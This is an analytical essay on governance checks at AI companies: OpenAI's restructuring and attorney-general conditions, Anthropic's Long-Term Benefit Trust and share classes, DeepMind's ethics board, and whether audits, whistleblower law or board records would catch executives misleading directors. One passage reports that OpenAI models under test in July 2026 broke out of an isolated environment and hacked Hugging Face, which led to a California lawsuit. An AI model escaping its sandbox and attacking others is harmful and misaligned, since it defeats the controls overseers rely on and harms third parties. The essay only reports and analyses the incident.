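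Members of the public can only ask an attorney general to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California over OpenAI's plan to restructure. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The campaign Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that the nonprofit's control over the business was at stake. Neither group could have enforced OpenAI's purpose without the attorneys general. Musk sued as a donor, but the jury decided only that he had sued too late.

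### Karnofsky's vote

An attorney general who supervises thousands of charities will usually notice a problem only if someone reports it or a document reveals it, so board minutes can matter long after a vote.

In 2019, while OpenAI was setting up its capped-profit company, the director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent.

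OpenAI responds that several employees recall Karnofsky abstaining, and that the minutes match their recollection. The minutes can't settle the matter because their accuracy is in dispute. The employees' memories are separate evidence, but they are years old and come from people with ties to the company. The notes have the advantage of being written at the time. It is also possible that Karnofsky said he could not support the plan, heard the lawyer's warning, and then said something that others took as agreement to abstain.

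If the notes are right, the change could have misled a regulator even though one vote probably made no difference to the result. Someone reading the minutes would have seen a director who stayed neutral, perhaps because of a conflict of interest, rather than one who thought the charity was getting too little. Whether the charity gets enough is among the main things an attorney general checks in a restructuring. Karnofsky could still have reported his objection himself, but an official who saw only an abstention would have had little reason to call him.

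### What the directors of a public benefit corporation owe

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not specify how much weight to give each.

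A director satisfies the duty if her decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is very easy to pass. Directors who nearly always chose the more profitable option could probably defend each choice as one that some sensible person would approve. For the purpose of personal liability, even a director who fails to balance the interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless she had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise.

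The word "informed" in the statute would do little to get directors correct information. If a chief executive wrongly tells them that a safety panel has approved a model, they may reasonably believe they are informed when they release it, and the statute's main effect would be to protect them from blame.

A director who thinks management is neglecting the public benefit starts, as in a charity, by trying to persuade a majority of the board. The statute gives the attorney general no special role. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, at least $2 million worth if that is less. The current threshold applies to any suit over the balance, whereas the one in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied to suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf.

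OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by the time of the Musk verdict, so the 2% stake needed to sue would be worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI's own nonprofit own far more than that, but few others could reach the threshold. If OpenAI listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million. That would let many more people sue, but all of them would be shareholders. Most people buy shares to make money, and the statute lets them claim that directors gave profit too little weight as well as too much.

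The intended beneficiaries have no right to enforce the purpose. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. People harmed by a company can sue it under other laws, but not for neglecting its purpose. The company must report on that purpose to its stockholders at least every two years, but it need not make the report public unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

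| Who objects | In a charity | In a Delaware public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of directors | Can overrule or dismiss management | Can overrule or dismiss management |
| One outvoted director | Can record a dissent, alert the attorney general and, in some states, sue | Can record a dissent and appeal to stockholders |
| The attorney general | Can investigate and ask a court to enforce the purpose | Has no special role in enforcing the balance |
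| Shareholders | There are none | Can sue with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of them if listed |
| The public | Can petition the attorney general | Cannot enforce the purpose |

### The conditions of October 2025

OpenAI now combines the two forms. Its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that runs the business. OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. Jennings spent more than a year on her review and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

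The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, but its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than the size of that stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Both attorneys general describe only the power to appoint as "sole", so someone else might also be able to remove a director, although only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

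The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI contains a stricter rule than the ordinary balancing duty. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests. The memorandum does not define these issues, so the directors could treat a cut in a safety team's computing power, for example, as a safety decision or as ordinary budgeting, where they can weigh investors' interests.

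The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. He receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus any additional safety information they are given.

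Even with these powers, Kolter would be misinformed along with the company's directors if an executive misreported a safety panel's approvals. His committee can review safety processes, so it should be able to request the panel's records, as Toner did over GPT-4, but someone would have to think to ask for them.

Bonta's office secured the right to meet OpenAI's senior managers every quarter and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to examine such a proposal. He can't veto it, though, so he would have to go to court if he couldn't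 persuade OpenAI to drop it.

The attorney general depends on OpenAI for information, much as OpenAI's directors do. His office states in the memorandum that it is "solely relying" on what OpenAI told it. The office's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. This gives OpenAI a legal reason to be candid, since an omission could reopen the deal, but the office would first have to discover it.

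The attorneys general also have interests of their own. The memorandum's opening pages mention jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) presents this commitment alongside those on safety and charitable assets. An official elected by Californians has reasons to want OpenAI to grow that the rest of humanity may not share, though nothing suggests that Bonta traded safety for jobs.

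### Two boards with mostly the same directors

By late 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the company's board. The review concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent, and suggests that the appointment was partly a response to bad publicity.

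A majority of the Foundation's 11 directors is six, so if Kolter and Christiano wanted the Foundation to replace the company's directors, they would need four colleagues to join them, all of whom sit on the company's board themselves. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide this training.

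The overlap has a benefit, since directors who sit on both boards hear about the business firsthand. A wholly separate Foundation board might be freer to object but know less about the business. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings is an attempt to combine independence with firsthand information. But with only two separate directors out of 11, OpenAI has chosen mostly shared information and very little independence between the boards.

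### The Foundation's stake and a possible listing

The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. About $140.2 billion of this was equity, and the rest was rights to further shares, which the 26% figure does not include. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, although Nadella testified that he was not aware of any grants by the nonprofit.

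The Foundation held 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, and its percentage falls whenever OpenAI sells new shares that the Foundation doesn't buy. If investors put $100 billion into a company worth $900 billion, a 26% stake shrinks to 23.4% of the larger company but is still worth $234 billion. This dilution reduces the Foundation's share of future profits but doesn't affect its Class N rights. The Foundation keeps those rights until it gives up the shares, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's board.

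In June 2026 OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, but said it had not decided when to list, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. It later postponed its plans to list. Asked whether OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027, Brockman said "I think so", according to the Russian trade site Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, which cites Reuters.

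### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. The company said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

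In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The claims include public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which is close to what Leike told the board in 2023. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was investing significantly more in safeguards.

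Claims like these do not depend on OpenAI's charitable purpose, so Bonta could also bring them against an ordinary company. They may also be easier to prove, because a court can decide whether a testing environment was unsafe without deciding what OpenAI's leaders were trying to achieve.

The safety committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. Its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models might have prevented it, but only if the committee's members had known that the testing environment was weak.

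### How xAI dropped its purpose

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to Delaware's. By May 2024 the company had given up that status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its purpose. The press reported the change more than a year later, after finding it in state records. Anyone who had relied on xAI's public purpose had no say in its removal, though Musk could fairly argue that the two cases differ legally because xAI was never a charity and did not raise tax-deductible donations.

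Delaware has made it easier for a company to drop its public benefit. The state used to require approval from the holders of two-thirds of the voting shares, and the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) lists a section on the votes required for certain amendments. The current subchapter has no such section, so a company can generally make the change if its board proposes it and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve.

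OpenAI could not do this as quietly, because the company needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval to change its mission, and the Foundation must notify California first. But that approval would still come mostly from people who are also directors of the company.

### Freedom to put the purpose first

Critics think these arrangements constrain OpenAI very little. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks Altman's dismissal, although his reinstatement supports a weaker version of Weissman's claim. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, also cites Altman's return in suggesting that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its commitments.

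The main defence of the public benefit corporation is that it gives directors more freedom. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public as well.

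Both sides can be right, because a rule that protects directors who put the purpose first may not make other directors do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of boards would sacrifice profit for their purpose if the law allowed it, but that at an ordinary company fear of a lawsuit would stop half of these. If the companies became public benefit corporations, the share of boards that sacrifice profit would rise from 20% to 40%. The other 60% would behave as before, and outsiders may not be able to tell which boards are which until the purpose conflicts with profit.

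OpenAI's mission-only rule goes further by requiring directors to ignore profit on safety questions. Its weakness is that the people most likely to know about a breach are the company's own executives and directors. The attorneys general can act if they find out, but a shareholder who profits from the breach has little reason to complain.

There is also little experience to draw on. Publicly traded public benefit corporations include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and all are much smaller than OpenAI. None of their boards has had to decide whether to give up hundreds of billions of dollars for a public purpose.

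## Trustees and ethics boards at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, but its founders thought that status was too weak on its own, because it doesn't make directors answer to anyone who represents the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's remedy, a group of five trustees with no financial stake who would eventually choose most of its directors. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, had tried something similar in 2014, when they got Google to promise an ethics board as a condition of buying their company.

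Neither body could do much about an executive who misled his directors unless its members found out, had the power to act, and kept that power long enough to use it.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic". Anthropic's wording leaves open whether management can block a candidate or only comment on one.

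Four of the first five trustees have left. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, resigned over a potential conflict of interest, and the researcher Paul Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, according to the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

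By October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists these four and reports that Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, which leaves one seat empty. The absence of Cuéllar, a former California judge, from the list implies that he left within about nine months of joining.

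The forum post objected that Anthropic had not replaced the trust's two experts on AI safety, Matheny and Christiano, with others. Two years later, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This may matter less for judging candor than for judging risk. Toner could ask for the safety panel's approvals without knowing how to train a model. But a trustee who has to decide whether a technical argument for a model's safety is sound needs technical expertise or an adviser who has it.

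Turnover among the trustees may be a bigger problem for judging candor. One way to catch a misleading executive is to compare what he says now with what he said two years ago, but only Shah has been a trustee since the beginning.

### Three directors, or four

The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

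The trust has appointed directors including Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025; and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Anthropic said then that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. Kreps left the board the next month.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus lists five classes of shares, and only classes A and N carry a claim on the company's profits.

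| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders' personal holdings | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A limited set of special matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |
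| T | The trust | The election and removal of "Class T" directors |

A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four of them can therefore decide any general shareholder vote, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

Accounts differ on how many directors the trust controls. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the number at four of seven. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives a more precise breakdown, in which the trust elects three directors by itself, shareholders elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh. Appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will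 probably control.

If the trust and the founders disagreed, the seventh director could cast the deciding vote. Neither side alone could replace that director, who might therefore be the most independent member of the board. But if the seat were empty when the dispute began, the founders could keep it empty by rejecting every nominee, and the board could split three against three.

A tied board vote would favor management. The trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would need directors to do it. OpenAI's three independent directors faced the same risk of a tie in November 2023, and they could act only because Sutskever joined them.

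### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and allowed large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that the details were unclear and argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

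Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so they could not help to overrule the trust. But their lack of votes also meant the other stockholders needed fewer shares to reach a supermajority. If investors without votes own 30% of a company, for example, the holders of 56% of the shares can cast 80% of the votes.

After the listing, dissolving the trust instead takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders' votes, according to NPR. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That suggests the Class F share doesn't decide this vote, because if it did, the founders wouldn't need the employees.

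Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the trustees wanted to delay a model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and neutralise its rights.

Any one founder can prevent the trust from being dissolved by refusing to agree. If each of the seven had a 90% chance of agreeing and they decided independently, all seven would agree only 48% of the time. But the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so their decisions would hardly be independent, and the chance that all of them agree could be much closer to 90%.

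The new rules therefore protect the trust much better from outside investors than from the founders, who run the company and whose candor the trustees may have to judge. Outside investors could not dissolve the trust even if they bought every Class A share.

Anthropic's employees would have money at stake, as OpenAI's did when Thrive suspended its share purchase. NPR puts their combined equity at about $232 billion, so a dispute that cut the share price by 10% would cost them roughly $23 billion. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic allocates the employees' special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes would therefore have given up the most shares, though the charities they chose would also lose money if the price fell.

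Anthropic's contracts would make a pause expensive too. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under deals it cannot cancel. If directors stopped a training run, the company could still owe most of that money. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

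### What the trustees see

The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but this right doesn't let the trustees stop them. The trustees also advise the board and management on major decisions about AI's risks, which requires them to know about the models.

Most of what is publicly known about that information comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for handling the risks of more capable models. Under the October 2024 version, staff wrote a Capability Report on what a model could do and, if the model was dangerous enough, a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the company could go ahead. Before acting on their decision, they had to send it to the board and the trust, along with the report and any feedback from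 inside or outside the company.

Management therefore wrote both reports and made the decision before the trustees saw them. The feedback was the useful exception because it could show the trustees that someone had disagreed, but they would have had to trust management to pass on all of it.

Two of the co-founders, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, have served as the Responsible Scaling Officer. Both belong to Founder LLC, and each has one of the seven approvals needed to dissolve the trust. A trustee who suspected an error in one of these reports would thus be questioning someone who could help to abolish her position. (There is no public evidence that either man has misled the trustees.)

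Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the same officer, or to a director if the complaint concerned the officer. The policy gave them no direct way to report to the trustees. OpenAI's directors learned about the release in India from an employee who happened to speak to McCauley, and Anthropic's trustees might also have to rely on chance conversations.

The trustees could ask for more information. The trust is a stockholder, and Delaware law lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect some company records, although a 2025 change limits this mostly to formal records such as board minutes. The directors the trust elects have a wider right to information and could ask for raw test results, but like any outside directors, they would need a reason to ask.

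The public does not know how often the trustees meet with staff without an executive present, or whether they have ever rejected a report. Those facts would be better evidence of how well the trustees can judge management than their right to elect directors is.

### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Kaplan told Time that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

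This argument has some merit, because if the most careful company stops and the others don't, less careful ones will build the most powerful models. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing means giving something up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as taking a similar position, since he thinks Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

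Anthropic announced and explained the change, which is more than OpenAI did when *Our principles* left out the promise to assist a rival. This is what one would want from an executive who has honestly changed his mind. The new policy also requires regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes, but its own staff write those too.

The newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers five things that might make Anthropic delay its next training run. It dismisses the scaling policy, customers, computing partners and public shareholders, leaving only the trust.

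Very little is known about what the trustees did when the policy changed. Under the old rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. The trustees should therefore have heard about the rewrite beforehand. Their advice is not public, nor is any change management made because of it.

The trustees may have found the argument about competitors convincing. Their duty is to Anthropic's public purpose, and they could reasonably have thought that a pause by one company would not serve it. They may instead have objected and lost, or insisted on the Risk Reports in return for their support. Outsiders would not be able to tell which of these happened.

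The trustees also had no veto. If they had strongly opposed the rewrite, their remedy would have been to replace directors, and their appointees did not become a majority until April, two months later. The rewrite was therefore a poor test of the trust's power to stop management. Anthropic could easily have shown what the trustees think by publishing their advice.

### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, The Information reported that the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, said the next year that Google would eventually name the members, but it never published a list.

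According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, DeepMind's ethics board met only once, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended, along with Google's leaders. Musk's chief of staff recalled that Musk left with a very low opinion of the board. By the end of 2015, Musk had co-founded OpenAI to compete with Google, with Hoffman among its backers.

Google is unlikely to have wanted to show its most sensitive research to people who were funding a rival. Any outside body faces this difficulty, because the people who understand the technology well enough to question an executive often work for a competitor or might soon start one. Anthropic's trustees have no such obvious conflicts, but most of them have much less experience with AI.

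On paper, the ethics board may have had far more power than the trust has. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, under which the ethics board would take control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. The agreement is still secret, so outsiders can't tell who would have decided whether DeepMind had created AGI, what information the board would have received before then, or whether Google could change the terms.

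Those details would have determined whether the power had any practical effect. For example, if DeepMind's executives had been the ones to decide whether they had built artificial general intelligence, they could have postponed the transfer indefinitely by setting a high standard.

DeepMind was more open about a smaller body, the panel of unpaid outside reviewers it appointed in 2016 for its health business, which handled British patients' records. The reviewers could publish their findings, and they issued reports in 2017 and 2018. The panel ended when Google took over the health business, and it had no power to prevent its own closure.

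DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. They told employees about the plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. They considered adopting a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff in April that the talks were over. Google would instead rely on an ethics board made up mostly of its senior executives.

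DeepMind had little to bargain with against Google, which owned the company and could wait. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off a debt of about £1.1 billion. Its founders could have threatened to leave, and many of their researchers might have followed, but they would have needed someone else to pay for the computers.

Google DeepMind now reviews its work through internal councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the one on artificial general intelligence. Its members probably see far more than Anthropic's trustees do, since they work at the company, but they also report to the people they would have to challenge.

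In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition. He and his co-founders had reportedly obtained a ban on military uses of their technology when they sold DeepMind. He may well have changed his mind for good reasons, as Anthropic's leaders may have done a year later, but Google no longer had an outside body to ask him about the change.

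### Whether an unused power counts

The forum post's main complaint about Anthropic's trust was that nobody had seen it do anything the stockholders opposed. OpenAI's experience makes this a serious objection. Its directors had a much simpler legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they learned only by using it that they could not make the dismissal last.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the trustees' power to replace directors may restrain executives even if the trustees never use it. An executive who expects them to replace two directors over a reckless release may decide against the release or never propose it. Outsiders would then see a careful company and no action by the trustees. The trustees' choice of directors also affects many decisions in which no one overrules anyone.

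How well this works depends on what the trustees are likely to find out. Suppose that they have a 50% chance of discovering something that an executive wants to hide, a 40% chance of acting on it if they do, and a 50% chance of winning. He then has a 10% risk of losing his job. If he cares only about his own gains and losses, this will deter him only when losing the job would be more than ten times as bad for him as giving up his plan. If he can hide it well enough to reduce the chance of discovery to 10%, the risk falls to 2%. (The numbers are invented.)

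An unused power should therefore deter an open decision, such as releasing a model early, much better than it deters concealment. The trustees would certainly learn about the release, but they might never find out that a report had left out a failed test.

The absence of a public conflict between Anthropic's trustees and its executives doesn't show whether the executives have been candid. It is also weak evidence about the trust's power. If a trust with real power would clash publicly with management in 10% of years, and a powerless one in 5%, then three years without a clash should lower the estimated chance that the power is real only from 50% to 46%. DeepMind's ethics board, which seems to have met once, never clashed with Google in public either.

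## Which checks would have caught the disputed statements

Anthropic's trustees would have to discover that an executive had misled someone before they could act, and OpenAI's directors had the same problem in 2022 and 2023. The six incidents at OpenAI are a fairly good test of the remedies proposed since. In three of them, Altman reportedly said that someone else (the safety panel, the lawyers or McCauley) had agreed to something. In the other three, the directors complained that he hadn't told them about the launch of ChatGPT, his ownership of the Startup Fund or the release in India. Altman denies trying to deceive them, but a good check would correct an honest mistake as well as a lie.

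### Sending the panel's records to the board

The easiest remedy is for the release safety panel to send each decision to the directors itself, rather than through the chief executive. The directors would then have known in December 2022 that the panel had approved only one feature of GPT-4, and Altman would probably not have told them it had approved three. Toner got the same information, but only because she thought to ask for it.

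The panel's records would not have revealed the release in India, because the panel makes no decision about a model that bypasses it. The directors could have noticed the release by comparing the panel's decisions with a list of every model released, but a list of OpenAI's own releases might have left this one out because Microsoft released it. For GPT-4 Turbo, the records would have shown whether the panel reviewed the model, but not what the lawyers had said.

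Under a slightly broader rule, a director who hears from an executive that someone else has agreed to something important would confirm it with that person. This would cover two of the three disputed statements. The panel could have corrected the claim about its approvals, and Sutskever could have asked McCauley whether she wanted Toner off the board. The rule wouldn't have covered what Altman told Murati about the lawyers clearing GPT-4 Turbo, because she was not a director, but she checked with Kwon anyway.

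An executive could weaken these checks by keeping information out of the records. Panel members who know that directors will read their notes may argue by phone and write down only the result. The executive could also narrow the definition of a new model so that fewer models go to the panel. The disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo was partly about whether a new version needed a new review.

### Staff who work for the directors

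In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company, and suggest internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's own controls work. At OpenAI, this might have been two or three people whom only the independent directors could hire or dismiss, with the right to read internal messages and attend launch meetings.

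Such a team would have had a good chance of hearing about the ChatGPT launch, since a launch is hard to hide from people who work in the building. It could have asked Microsoft where it was using GPT-4. If it had kept a register of executives' financial interests, it would have had to ask who owned the Startup Fund. It would probably not have learned what Altman privately told Sutskever about Toner.

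AI companies have promised little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and seven companies scored zero on the involvement of internal audit. The scores cover only the published policies, so some companies may have auditors they don't mention there.

A chief executive who cannot dismiss the board's staff can still leave them out of meetings. They may also need his goodwill to get a better job at the company. Schuett and colleagues describe how Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned. The board's staff at OpenAI could have resigned too, but the directors would then have lost their source of information.

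### Protected reports from employees

The directors heard about the release in India from an employee, and other employees were afraid that Altman would find out if they talked. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, addresses this fear. It bans retaliation against certain employees who report serious risks, and it requires large AI developers to let them report anonymously inside the company. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with any officer or director accused in a report.

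The law covers fewer people and problems than this might suggest. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reason to believe one of two things:

- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
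- The company has broken the law's transparency and safety rules, which require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

Campbell did not think the model released in India posed a huge risk, so an employee could have used SB 53 to report the release only if OpenAI had published a framework that required the panel's review. An employee could have reported GPT-4 Turbo only if there had been such a framework and someone had skipped the review. If Murati is right that she made sure the panel reviewed the model, an employee could have reported only that Altman had misquoted a lawyer, which SB 53 doesn't cover. The law would not have covered the Startup Fund or the remarks about Toner either.

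Even a much broader law might not have exposed the false statement about GPT-4's features. The employees who knew what the panel had approved had no reason to know what Altman had told the directors.

These examples also work only if SB 53 would have applied to OpenAI at the time, and it probably would not have. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most outside estimates put GPT-4 below that. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must provide an anonymous channel, and OpenAI almost certainly earned less than that in both 2021 and 2022.

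California's general whistleblower law protects employees in every industry who report suspected legal violations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That law would have covered more of OpenAI's staff, but most of the six incidents were not obviously illegal. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel.

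The law keeps a report from an executive only if the employee accuses him of wrongdoing. If someone had reported the release in India without blaming anyone, the company would have had to share the report with Altman, who was both an officer and a director. If the report had accused him, other officers would still have received it, and one of them could have told him. If only five people knew about the release, he might have guessed who wrote the report.

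### Audits that go to the state and audits that go to the board

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill, details how the audits would work, but it is an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

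Under that text, a large developer hires an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law, including the requirement to comply with its own safety framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

An audit like this would probably have found the release in India, again if a framework had required the panel to review it first. It could also have confirmed that the panel had approved only one feature of GPT-4. But the auditor would have compared the company's conduct with its framework, not with what Altman told the board. To notice a discrepancy, a director would have had to read the audit and remember Altman's statement, perhaps a year after he made it.

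The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The bill does not require the company to give the report to its directors, but they would know that a full version existed and could ask for it, whereas Toner and McCauley did not know about the release in India.

A company could weaken the audit by writing a vague framework. If OpenAI had promised only that its panel "may" review new models, skipping a review would not have broken the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important decisions. The company can also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, and it chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year.

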